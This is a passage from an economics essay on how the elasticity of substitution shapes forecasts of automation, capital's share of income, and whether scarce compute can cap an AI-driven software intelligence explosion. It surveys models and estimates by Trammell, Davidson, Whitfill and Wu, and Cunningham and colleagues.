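
The exponent on capital, which a standard Cobb-Douglas function treats as constant, is now the share of tasks that machines can do. If this share rises from a third to a half, a later thousandfold increase in capital multiplies output by 32 instead of 10.

Aghion and colleagues then make the tasks complements. Spreading capital evenly over the automated tasks gives each of them K/γ, and each human task gets L/(1 − γ). Putting these amounts into a CES average over all tasks gives

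Y = [γ^(1/σ) K^ρ + (1−γ)^(1/σ) L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

This is an ordinary CES function with a fixed σ, except that its weights depend on γ. The ratio of capital's share to labour's share is

s/(1−s) = (γ/(1−γ))^(1/σ) (K/L)^ρ.

Automation raises capital's share, and so its output elasticity, while more capital lowers both, as in Benjamin Jones's model of research. The table starts from an economy in which σ is 0.5, machines do half the tasks, and capital's elasticity is one third. It compares a case where only capital grows with one where automation also advances, just fast enough to keep the elasticity at one third.

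| Capital (multiple of today's) | Output, no new automation | Elasticity, no new automation | Share of tasks automated to keep elasticity at 1/3 | Output with that automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.43 | 0.05 | 76 percent | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.50 | 0.0005 | 97 percent | 266 |

With automation, a thousand times as much capital raises output by far more than the tenfold that a Cobb-Douglas function would predict. People do only 3 percent of the tasks, so each of those tasks gets 16 times as many workers as before. When tasks are complements, automation therefore acts like an increase in the number of workers, while spreading the existing capital across more tasks.

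Automation is a form of biased technical change. Capital grows while its share stays at one third, so an economist who overlooked the automation would estimate a σ of 1 instead of 0.5.

Automation is not guaranteed to keep pace with capital. Aghion and colleagues write that whether it does depends on detailed assumptions about how automation happens, and that economists don't know enough to make those assumptions.

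Automation also raises output only if capital is plentiful enough, meaning that K/γ exceeds L/(1 − γ). Otherwise the machines are spread so thinly that less of a newly automated task gets done than before. Similarly, in the model of the US economy in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* (Luduvice and Pinheiro, 2026), doubling the weight on AI in the production function lowers output by about 1.9 percent, because the economy comes to rely on an input it barely has. Real firms would avoid this loss by leaving the extra tasks to people until they had enough AI.

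### From complements to perfect substitutes

Once firms can make that choice, σ itself can change. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works this out for AI research. A laboratory has L human researchers and enough computing power to run AI systems that do the work of X researchers. AI can do a share γ of the tasks, people can do all of them, and the laboratory assigns both so as to get the most research done. Its research capacity is

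R = [γ^(1/σ) X^ρ + (1−γ)^(1/σ) L^ρ]^(1/ρ) if γ is below X/(L + X), and

R = L + X if γ is above it.

Below the threshold, people do only the tasks that AI cannot do, so people and AI are complements, with the same σ as the tasks. Above it, AI is scarce enough that some people also work on the tasks it can do. An extra researcher then adds exactly as much as an extra researcher's worth of AI, so σ between people and AI is infinite.

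The table shows how the research capacity of a hypothetical laboratory, measured in researchers, varies with the amount of AI. The laboratory has 100 researchers and a σ of 0.5 between tasks.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI worth 300 researchers | AI worth 600 | AI worth 300,000 | Unlimited AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 171 | 175 | 178 | 178 |
| 50 percent | 300 | 343 | 400 | 400 |
| 75 percent | 400 | 640 | 1,595 | 1,600 |
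| 90 percent | 400 | 700 | 9,737 | 10,000 |
| 100 percent | 400 | 700 | 300,100 | Unlimited |

With AI worth 300 researchers, the threshold is 75 percent. Doubling the AI adds 14 percent to capacity when AI can do half the tasks and 75 percent when it can do 90 percent of them. An estimate made when AI can do half the tasks would therefore be much too low for a laboratory with more capable AI. The laboratory would also get little warning, because capacity and its slope change smoothly at the threshold and only σ jumps.

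The jump can reverse, however, because the threshold X/(L + X) rises as the laboratory adds AI. When AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, people and AI are perfect substitutes only until the AI is worth 900 researchers. After that, AI can cover all its tasks without help, people do only the other 10 percent, and σ drops back to 0.5. A forecaster who measured an infinite σ when the AI was worth 300 researchers, and assumed it would last, would predict a capacity of 300,100 after a thousandfold increase in AI, which is 31 times too high.

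Tadepalli counts the computing power that runs AI researchers but not what they need for experiments, and he assumes that AI never quite automates 100 percent of tasks. Under these assumptions, progress keeps accelerating only if the human share of tasks shrinks fast enough and the amount of research AI gets from each unit of computing power grows fast enough. His calibration suggests that the second condition is harder to meet.

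In a model by Trammell and Korinek, by contrast, accumulating capital makes the inputs better substitutes. Firms can use capital either as ordinary equipment or as robots that can do everything workers do. At first firms build no robots because workers are cheaper, but wages rise as equipment accumulates, and eventually a robot is worth its cost. If equipment has an output elasticity of one third and a robot that replaces one worker costs 100 units of capital, firms start building robots when capital reaches 50 units per worker. Up to that point the economy is exactly Cobb-Douglas, so even an economist with perfect data would measure a constant elasticity of one third and a σ of 1. From there, a thousandfold increase in capital multiplies output by 334, compared with 10 under the old function, and capital's elasticity rises to 0.998.

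Whether the rise in elasticity lasts depends on the tasks that machines cannot do. In Trammell and Korinek's model, robots can do every task, so adding capital never brings the bottleneck back. Trammell and Korinek conclude that if machines that can do all work are possible, however expensive, rising wages will eventually make them profitable, whether or not economic data suggest that this is close.

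### Capital in the 22nd century

Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, argues that capital and labour are complements today because automation is incomplete. A factory, for example, produces very little with hardly anyone to run it. Once AI and robots can make everything people consume, output can grow with capital alone. A σ above 1 is enough for this; substitution need not be perfect, and workers may still make the machines somewhat more productive. Trammell expects substitutability to rise as automation advances, though perhaps not smoothly.

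In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel apply this to inequality. The economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate indefinitely because the rich save more and earn higher returns. This raises income inequality without limit only if capital's share of income does not fall as capital accumulates, which requires a σ of at least 1. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital's share in rich countries has stayed between about 20 and 40 percent and inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which suggests that labour was the bottleneck. They argue that he will be right after full automation, because σ will be above 1 and capital's share will approach 100 percent.

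They define full automation as a world with abundant capital in which machines can make every good or a close substitute for it. Full automation therefore depends on consumers' preferences as well as on technology. If people still wanted human teachers and musicians however good machines became, they would spend a growing share of their income on those services, and labour would remain a bottleneck.

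The economist Garett Jones, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026), suggests that as long as the economy exists for humans, capital and labour could stay close to perfect complements, and an astronomical increase in capital would shrink its share to zero. He adds that capital's share could also fall to zero if the two were perfect substitutes and capital became so abundant that it was free, like air. Marginal Revolution presents this as a thought experiment, not a prediction, but it does show that abundance alone does not determine who gets the income. According to Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, however, it is labour's share that falls towards zero in every canonical model of automation once automation is advanced enough.

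The economist Brian Albrecht (2026) replies in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that most estimates put σ well below 1. This objection is weak because Trammell and Patel cite and accept those estimates. Their claim is about machines that the estimates don't cover, and Albrecht himself finds it plausible that AI will make substitution easy.

Albrecht's better argument is that easy substitution is "a local condition". A σ above 1 means that capital's share rises as capital accumulates, but the share may stop at 70 percent. To reach 100 percent, either σ must be infinite or capital must grow without limit relative to labour. Such growth requires that the return on one more machine always covers its loss of value plus what savers demand for waiting. He suggests that AI hardware might lose 30 percent of its value a year, mostly because better models appear, and that savers might want another 3 percent.

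This is a demanding condition. In a CES function with σ = 2 and an initial capital share of one third, the return on extra capital falls towards a third of its initial level as capital per worker grows. To stay above 33 percent a year forever, the return would have to start at 99 percent or more. If it started at 66 percent, it would fall to 33 percent once capital per worker had grown to 16 times its initial level. Investors would then stop adding capital, and capital's share would settle at two thirds.

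This calculation holds technology fixed, which favours Albrecht's argument. Better machines would raise the return again. Improvements in chips hurt the owners of old ones, but they also let the same savings buy more computing power each year, so effective capital could keep growing even if its dollar value did not. Still, Albrecht is right that a σ above 1 doesn't by itself take labour's share to zero.

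Trammell and Patel make a similar concession about the past. To explain why capital's share in Britain and France did not rise when capital was scarce in the mid-twentieth century, they suggest that the first doubling of capital may reduce its usefulness only a little, while later doublings reduce it much more. After the wars, for example, workers may have known how to use far more machines than they had. Economists who measured σ during such a recovery would have found a high value, but it would have fallen once the machines were replaced.

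### Past estimates and future machines

Recent estimates of the current σ are mostly below one. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate σ between capital and labour at 0.92 for the United States from 1954 to 2019, and at 0.72 for eleven other countries, with a much wider margin of error. Luduvice and Pinheiro treat AI chips as a separate kind of capital, whose quality-adjusted stock grew from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024. They estimate a σ of about 0.89 between this AI capital and a bundle of skilled workers and their equipment. AI's weight in production is only about 2.4 percent.

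The small weight limits a forecast more than σ does. If AI's cost share in the bundle were also 2.4 percent, unlimited AI could raise the bundle's output by only 22 percent under a CES function with a σ of 0.89. With a share of 50 percent, the same σ would allow a 270-fold increase. The estimate describes how firms combined people with the AI of 2024 and earlier, and does not predict how many more tasks AI will learn to do.

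A modeller can't answer that question by raising σ inside an estimated CES function either. Trammell shows that the result depends on which parameter the modeller holds fixed, and even the choice of units can decide it. Suppose a CES function has a σ of 0.5 and labour earns two thirds of income, and σ then rises to infinity while the weights stay the same. If the modeller measures capital so that each worker has one unit today, wages don't change. If the units are a tenth as large, the function needs different weights to fit today's data equally well, and wages fall by 94 percent when σ rises.

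Past estimates are most useful for machines that will do the same tasks as today's, only more cheaply. For machines that take over new tasks, it would help more to know which tasks they can do, at what cost, and how much of the work remains for people. Tractors, for instance, gradually replaced horses on American farms between 1910 and 1960. Farm accounts from 1900 could have shown how well horses and ploughs worked together, but not how soon tractors would replace the horses. Replacement did not make horses worthless, since, as Trammell and Korinek point out, total spending on them has gone up and down since then without approaching zero.

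## Can more researchers make up for scarce compute?

Once AI systems can do an AI researcher's job, a company can run more of these researchers on the same chips by improving its software, but it can't get more chips that way. The number of chips matters because researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea works. A million extra researchers sharing today's chips might spend most of their time waiting for results, or they might choose their experiments so well that the shortage of chips hardly slows them down.

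The dispute is about σ between cognitive labour and research compute, the compute used for experiments. If σ is below 1 and research compute is fixed, software can improve only so fast, however many researchers there are. That would make it hard to sustain a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips.

### A ceiling borrowed from manufacturing

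Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that AI research needs both cognitive effort and data from experiments, and that if the two are complements, any acceleration lasts only until research compute runs short. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it used Oberfield and Raval's figure of about 0.7 for capital and labour in American manufacturing. At that value, it concluded, the acceleration would end before software had become ten times as efficient.

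Tom Davidson of Forethought, who disagrees with this conclusion, reconstructed the argument with a CES function that gives labour and compute equal weights:

P = [½L^ρ + ½K^ρ]^(1/ρ).

P is the pace of software progress, L is cognitive labour and K is research compute, each as a multiple of its level today. If K stays at 1 and L grows without limit, P approaches a ceiling of 2^(−1/ρ). The table shows this ceiling for several values of ρ, and the ceiling if compute has a weight of two thirds.

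| ρ | σ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling, equal weights | Ceiling, compute weight of 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 6 | 2.8 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 | 7.6 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 13 | 102 | 15 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | None | None |

The two-thirds weight comes from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries in 2024, so compute's share was 59 percent. Leaving out non-research staff and including equity and a wider range of research costs raises the share to about 75 percent.

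The ceiling depends heavily on which estimate of ρ is borrowed. Davidson reports that economists' estimates range from −1.2 to −0.15. With equal weights, these give ceilings from about 2 to about 100.

Epoch AI also found that, of the software fields it had studied, AI had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, each around three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but as Epoch AI concedes, it doesn't show that researchers cannot replace them. Epoch AI considered an explosion unlikely but did not rule it out, because the evidence was poor.

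### Davidson's objections

Davidson points out that economists usually estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold. A software intelligence explosion would raise that ratio by several orders of magnitude. Nobody has tested the CES function over such a range, and he calls the extrapolation "truly heroic". His caution seems right, given how little the curves in the three-curve example differ after one doubling. But it only gives a reason to distrust the ceiling of 6. The true ceiling could just as well be lower, so Davidson needs other arguments to show that σ is higher in AI research than in factories.

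The factory estimates measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. AI researchers would become more numerous, smarter and faster, and because research is so intellectual, improving the quality of the work might make up for scarce compute better than adding researchers would.

Experiments can also come to need less compute. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so the number of experiments can grow even if the number of chips doesn't. A sceptic could reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, and that their number stays fixed. Davidson answers that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's total AI compute over the past ten years, so the world can now run far fewer experiments of that kind, yet algorithmic progress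 has not slowed. This is reasonable evidence about the field as a whole, but weaker evidence about a single company, which may have kept its own number of large experiments steady by spending more.

Davidson also expects AI to find new ways of doing research that need less compute, much as σ seems to be higher in the long run than in the short run for ordinary capital and labour. Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise their research within days or weeks rather than decades. In an extreme case, which he credits to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, enough AI researchers could do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads instead of running the experiment. That would not help if the stock of chips were fixed, because the AI researchers would need chips to run on.

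Finally, Davidson thinks the implied ceilings are too low. With unlimited cognitive labour, a company could run smaller experiments, stop the unpromising ones early and optimise every part of its software. After discussing these options with AI researchers, he considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 doubtful, and concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He infers this range from his intuition about the ceiling, and it depends on the equal weights. If compute's weight is two thirds, a ceiling of 30 requires a ρ of about −0.12 instead of −0.2.

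He adds that within his range the exact value of ρ matters little until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. In the table, it seems to matter sooner. With ten times the labour, the pace is 2.8 at ρ = −0.2 and 3.2 at ρ = 0, but with a thousand times the labour, it is three times as high at ρ = 0 as at ρ = −0.2.

Davidson tentatively puts the chance of an explosion at 10 to 40 percent, despite the bottleneck. He defines an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) in under a year without more hardware.

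### One slow employee and an abacus

Greenblatt objects to the ceiling differently, by imagining a company with today's chips but only one employee, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than a normal researcher. Today's AI companies already work far more than six times as fast as Bob could. Yet if Bob set his own inputs to 1 and assumed equal weights and a ρ of −0.4, he would wrongly conclude that even billions of superintelligent colleagues would speed up his research no more than sixfold. By the same method, a company with today's staff but only an abacus would wrongly conclude that modern chips would make it at most six times as fast.

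Bob wrongly assumes equal weights. Suppose equal weights are correct for a company with 1,000 normal researchers. Bob then supplies a ten-thousandth of that company's labour, and the same function puts his pace at about 1/1,900 of the company's. At Bob's starting point, the output elasticity of labour is 0.98 instead of 0.5, and his ceiling is about 10,600 times his own pace. The thought experiment is therefore consistent with the CES function, but it shows that we can't interpret a ceiling without measuring how scarce each input is at the start.

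Today's companies pay top researchers very high salaries, and their researchers keep asking for more compute, so neither input seems to be a hard bottleneck yet. This rules out Bob's situation and the abacus, but it isn't enough to establish that the weights are equal. The weight on compute could be one half or two thirds, and at ρ = −0.2 the ceiling would be 32 in the first case and 7.6 in the second.

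Low values of σ fit poorly with the history of AI research. By Greenblatt's rough estimate, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet set off the deep learning boom, while the number of researchers at the frontier has grown by three or four orders of magnitude. With ρ at −0.4, a 10,000-fold rise in compute per researcher should have cut spending on compute relative to labour by a factor of 40. Compute still accounts for more than half of OpenAI's research budget, so in 2012 it would have had to account for about 99 percent of a typical budget. It is hard to believe that extra researchers were nearly useless then, as this would imply.

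The inputs in a CES function are effective quantities, which nobody has measured. Better tools may have made each researcher far more productive, and much of the extra compute may have gone into duplicate experiments, so effective compute per unit of effective research labour may have grown much less than 10,000-fold. The same problem stops economists from identifying σ between capital and labour when technology changes.

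The other reply is that compute has become far cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so companies would have bought more of it per researcher at any σ above zero. To estimate σ, we have to compare the change in compute per researcher with the change in relative prices.

### What four AI companies bought

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wanted to do, and that AI did none of the research itself before 2025. These assumptions let them estimate σ with the usual regression of the input ratio (research compute per employee) on relative prices (the wage divided by the price of compute). The regression included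 a separate constant for each company and used 27 observations, one per company per year.

Most of the data required some guesswork:

- Staff numbers come from the business database PitchBook, which does not separate researchers from other employees.
- Wages come from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. Whitfill and Wu filled the other gaps with job advertisements, salary websites and news reports.
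- The price of compute is the rental price of the chips that each company was probably using.
- Training compute is the sum of published estimates for each company's notable models.
- Research compute is one third of training compute for every company in every year, because a news report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024.

The regression gave a σ of 2.58, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes. As compute became much cheaper, the companies bought so much more of it that its share of spending rose.

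Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which researchers need experiments near the scale of the largest models. They replaced research compute with the number of these "frontier experiments" a company can run. This number equals research compute divided by training compute, multiplied by a constant that reflects how well results from small experiments carry over to large ones. In the regression, the change amounts to adding training compute as a variable. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without more frontier experiments.

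An invented example shows how the same history can support such different answers. Suppose that over a decade wages stay the same, the price of compute falls by 90%, research compute per employee rises 100-fold, training runs become 1,000 times larger and algorithms become 100 times more efficient.

| What researchers need | Its price | Amount per employee | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | Falls 10-fold | Rises 100-fold | 2 |
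| Compute adjusted for better algorithms | Falls 1,000-fold | Rises 10,000-fold | 1.33 |
| Frontier experiments | Rises 100-fold | Falls 10-fold | 0.5 |

Experiments that must grow in scale with the largest models become more expensive even as chips become cheaper. If companies still pay for nearly as many experiments per employee, staff and experiments must be hard to substitute for each other. The second table gives Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ from their main sample and from several checks.

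| Sample or method | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate changes in pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but that overstates how robust the raw-compute version is. Changing how they calculate compute prices lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1 but not significantly different from it. The estimate from 2020 onwards is not significantly different from 1 either.

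The frontier-experiments version has a worse problem because it assumes that research compute is always a third of training compute. The number of frontier experiments a company can run then never changes, so one of the two inputs in the production function is constant. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio changed a lot. Training compute also appears on both sides of the regression, which helps explain why this version fits 98 percent of the variation.

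The compute figures are also far too low. At rental prices, they imply that OpenAI used roughly $30 million of research compute in 2023 and 2024 combined, but it spent $1 billion in 2024 alone. If the figures were too low by the same factor every year, the estimate of σ would not change, but there is no particular reason to expect that. Companies that are hiring as fast as they can, or getting discounts on large chip orders, also may not be using the cost-minimising mix of researchers and compute.

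Whitfill and Wu take the size of the change in σ as evidence for the frontier-experiments version. If raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed σ. This is a fair argument against the raw-compute version but a weak one for the alternative, because adding a variable to a misspecified regression can also make the estimate less accurate. The study seems more useful for showing what the answer depends on than for either of its two estimates.

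They also accept that σ may not be constant over time. If it starts above 1 and later falls below 1, an explosion could begin and then fizzle out. This might happen if researchers learned a great deal from small experiments at first and then ran out of questions that small experiments could answer. Suppose, with equal weights, that σ is 2 until labour has grown tenfold and 0.5 afterwards. Progress would be 4.3 times as fast as today when σ changed, and could never exceed 18 times today's pace. If σ stayed at 2, progress would pass 25,000 times today's pace once labour had grown 100,000-fold.

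### Letting ideas make the chips more productive

A ceiling calculated from a CES function describes what happens when labour rises and nothing else changes. During an explosion, software improves as well, and it could make both researchers and experiments cheaper to run. For a company with constant compute, some critics of the CES approach therefore prefer to extend the ideas production function introduced at the beginning, so that existing ideas raise the productivity of both inputs. With a general production function F for research effort, this gives

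Ȧ = A^(1−β) F(A^u K, A^v L)^λ.

A is the level of software technology, u is the percentage increase in experiments per chip when A rises by one percent, and v is the corresponding increase for research labour. K and L are now the physical inputs, which stay fixed. As before, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures the loss from duplicated work. The next table gives the condition for progress to keep accelerating, where k is compute's weight in F. It also applies the condition to the case that Whitfill and Wu analysed, in which better software adds researchers but not experiments (u = 0, v = 1).

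| σ | Progress keeps accelerating if | With u = 0 and v = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | λ × the smaller of u and v exceeds β | β is negative |
| 1 | λ[ku + (1−k)v] exceeds β | λ(1−k) exceeds β |
| Above 1 | λ × the larger of u and v exceeds β | λ exceeds β |

If u is zero and σ is below 1, an explosion requires a negative β, which means that each advance makes the next one proportionally easier. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because human researchers could then cause an explosion without any help from AI. If u and v are equal, σ drops out of the condition, because both inputs grow together and neither becomes scarce relative to the other. At ρ = −0.4, even unlimited labour could at first raise research effort to only six times today's level, but doubling the efficiency of experiments would raise that limit to 12 times.

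The usual version of this alternative makes F a Cobb-Douglas function, so it has no ceiling at any level of technology. Progress accelerates or slows down depending on whether the combined gain in productivity exceeds β. But this version assumes that σ is 1, and that assumption still matters when u and v differ. Suppose that λ is 0.5, β is 0.2, u is 0.3, v is 1 and k is one half, so that the average of u and v is 0.65. Progress accelerates if σ is 1, since 0.5 × 0.65 is 0.325, which is more than β, but slows down if σ is below 1, since 0.5 × 0.3 is 0.15, which is less than β. Nobody has measured u or v for automated research, and both would presumably fall as software approached the physical limits of the chips.

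Whitfill and Wu accept the argument for raw compute, but it doesn't work for frontier experiments. A better algorithm raises the effective compute of the largest training run and of the experiments equally, so the company can still run only as many experiments at that scale as before. A company could avoid this limit by training models of constant capability with less and less compute, which would give it more AI researchers for a while, but not smarter ones.

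A σ of 1 is also not enough for an explosion if u is zero. An explosion needs returns to software research, λ/β, above 1. Ho and Whitfill estimate them at between about 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI, but with a Cobb-Douglas function and a compute weight of two thirds, only a third of the returns count, which leaves 0.4 to 0.6. Davidson thinks returns would be comfortably high enough at σ = 1. If the compute needed to run an experiment fell as fast as the compute needed to run a researcher, the full returns would count, so the disagreement depends on u as well as on σ.

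Time may also limit research, however much compute is available. Ho and Whitfill point out that the standard ideas production function implies that a large enough research staff could make unlimited progress in five minutes, although some experiments have to run one after another. They report Philip Trammell's proposal to treat research effort and the current level of technology as complements. Adding researchers would then speed up progress only up to a limit at any moment, but the limit would rise as technology improves. Such a function is harder to estimate.

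### Evidence from 2026

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the evidence on compute as mixed. The limited data suggest that a software-driven intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow, but it is unclear whether experiments do need this.

How far more researchers can make up for scarce compute depends largely on whether discoveries made with small models also work in large ones. Josephson considers this a crux in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. If researchers could extrapolate reliably from experiments at a thousandth of full scale, they could run a thousand times as many with the same compute. A constant advantage like this would not change Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ, but if AI kept getting better at extrapolating, researchers could run steadily more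 experiments on the same chips.

Some evidence suggests that scale matters. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, much of the measured efficiency gain may come from a handful of innovations that help more with more training compute. Small experiments would understate the value of these innovations, and a company with fixed compute could not scale them up to get the extra benefit. The analysis also offers a point in favour of an explosion, since some earlier forecasts relied on estimates of software progress that were too low.

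Cunningham and colleagues list experimental compute among the inputs that could weaken the feedback from AI capabilities to better algorithms. If that happened, progress in their model could accelerate for a while and then slow down.

Tadepalli published the newest calibration in October 2026, but it includes no new estimate of σ between labour and research compute. For that he cites Whitfill and Wu, whose results range from near-perfect complements to substitutes. His baseline σ of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, is for substitution between research tasks and comes from GATE, Epoch AI's model of how AI automates the economy. An explosion occurs in 49 percent of his simulations, and learning the exact value of that σ would remove only 2 percent of the uncertainty about whether one occurs. The simulations leave out the compute that experiments need, so we can't tell from them how many of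 the explosions a shortage of it would prevent.

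## When AI improves AI research: feedback with changing elasticities

Scarce compute is one of the things that could weaken the feedback from better AI to faster AI research. Whether the feedback can sustain itself depends on several elasticities combined, any of which may be changing. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published a rule for combining them. The rule applies to a single moment, so its result can change when the elasticities do.

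### The loop condition

In their basic model, A is algorithmic efficiency. Between 2019 and 2026, the compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, fell 700-fold, so on that measure A rose 700-fold. The level of A affects the pace of further improvement, Ȧ, through two feedback loops:

- Existing algorithms make new ones easier or harder to find. The elasticity of this loop is 1 − β, where β is the fishing-out exponent.
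- Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI speeds up research. If one percent more A raises capability by p percent, and one percent more capability raises the pace of discovery by q percent, the strength of this loop is p × q.

With the number of human researchers and the amount of compute fixed, multiplying the elasticities along each loop and then adding the loops gives a total of 1 − β + pq. If the total is 1.15, one percent more A raises Ȧ by 1.15 percent, so the growth rate Ȧ/A rises by about 0.15 percent. Progress then speeds up without extra researchers or compute, which Cunningham and colleagues call a self-sustaining acceleration. The growth rate falls if the total is below 1 and stays constant if it is exactly 1.

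For example, if β is 0.5, p is 6.5 and q is 0.05, the second loop has a strength of about 0.33 and the total is 0.83, so progress slows down. If q doubles to 0.1, the total rises to 1.15. When the total passes 1, the growth rate stops falling and begins to rise, but the pace of research does not change abruptly.

If the total stayed at 1.15 forever, A would reach infinity in a finite time. If it instead started at 1.15 and dropped by 0.05 with every doubling of A, growth would speed up for only three doublings, peak at 17 percent above its original rate, and return to that rate after six doublings. So if we measured a total of 1.15 today, we would know that progress is accelerating, but not how long the acceleration will last. The total could also rise, for instance if AI learned to do more research tasks.

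### Growth spurts

AI will probably help with some parts of AI development more than others. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training method that uses two algorithms whose compute costs add:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

AI improves the second algorithm but not the first. The elasticity of overall efficiency with respect to A₂ is A₁/(A₁ + A₂), which is the second algorithm's share of total compute. As A₂ improves, this share falls towards zero, and the feedback from A₂ to AI capability falls with it.

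The table shows an example in which the two algorithms start with equal compute. The direct loop for A₂ has a strength of 0.5, and the loop through AI capability has a strength of 3 times the second algorithm's share of compute. Efficiency and growth rates are multiples of their starting values.

| A₂ | Second algorithm's share of compute | Loop total for A₂ | Growth rate of A₂ | Overall efficiency, A | Growth rate of A |
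|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 33% | 1.5 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 17% | 1.0 | 2.07 | 1.67 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.77 | 1.90 | 1.82 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.53 | 0.78 | 1.98 | 0.02 |

The growth rate of A₂ keeps rising until the second algorithm is five times as efficient as at the start. The growth rate of overall efficiency peaks much sooner, when A₂ has risen by about two thirds, and is never more than 14 percent above its initial value. Overall efficiency can't double, because the first algorithm still uses its half of the original compute. But a forecaster who measured the elasticities at the start and held them constant would conclude that doubling overall efficiency quadruples its growth rate, and would predict infinite efficiency in finite time.

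Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. It stalls unless AI also starts to improve the first algorithm. They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as in making models run faster, and least where checking takes many, such as in designing new architectures.

Spurts can also end because an algorithm reaches its ceiling. If a kernel, a low-level program that carries out a model's arithmetic on a chip, already uses the chip at 50 percent efficiency, researchers can at most double its speed. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may still have much room to improve.

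### Picking the low apples

Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty proposed another reason for short spurts in their 2026 apple-picking model. Improvements to algorithms are like apples on a tree, and an AI system can only reach those below a certain height. Adding more AI systems of the same ability gets the reachable apples picked faster, but doesn't bring higher ones within reach.

Suppose that every $1,000 spent on AI search finds half of the improvements still within reach. The first $5,000 finds 97 percent of them, so spending another $5,000 raises the total found by only 3 percent. The elasticity of discovery with respect to search spending starts near 1 and falls almost to zero. A more capable model would bring new improvements within reach, and the elasticity would rise again.

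Cunningham and colleagues see some support for this in an experiment by METR, which asked AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 per one percent of speed-up, and the returns to spending on them diminished much more slowly. The agents' curve comes from a single run on a single task, so it is only suggestive.

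If the result holds more widely, it weakens another feedback loop. AI can make inference more efficient, which lets a company run more AI researchers on its chips, and those researchers can then improve training algorithms. This loop could push the total feedback above 1 even if the main loop were too weak to do so alone. But it works only if extra AI researchers keep finding improvements, and in the NanoGPT experiment extra spending soon stopped helping.

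Tadepalli points out that the apple-picking model treats AI labour as abundant, so it leaves out the possibility that a company has too few AI researchers to pick even the low apples.

### Faster algorithms without faster capabilities

Progress in algorithms (A) can accelerate while progress in capabilities does not. The growth rate of capability equals the growth rate of A multiplied by p, the elasticity of capability with respect to A. If p falls as A rises, this partly or wholly cancels the acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues therefore add a superelasticity, the percentage change in p when A rises by one percent, to the loop total. With a loop total of 1.15, algorithms accelerate, but a superelasticity of −0.3 brings the sum down to 0.85, so capability growth keeps slowing.

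They think this is most plausible for broad capabilities, those that matter to the wider economy. The feedback needs only the narrow capabilities that are useful for improving algorithms. AI might become superhuman at optimising code and still lack the data to learn messier work. Narrow progress could also lead to broader progress, for example if AI found algorithms that learned from far fewer examples.

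Their near-zero estimate of the superelasticity for capability as a whole rests on the assumption that making algorithms twice as efficient has the same effect as doubling training compute, at any scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that this is wrong for the past decade. They retrained older language-model designs with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the results to the largest training runs. As Tadepalli reports their figures, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which changes that depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700 and changes independent of scale only about 2.6, or 9 percent a year.

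Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T,

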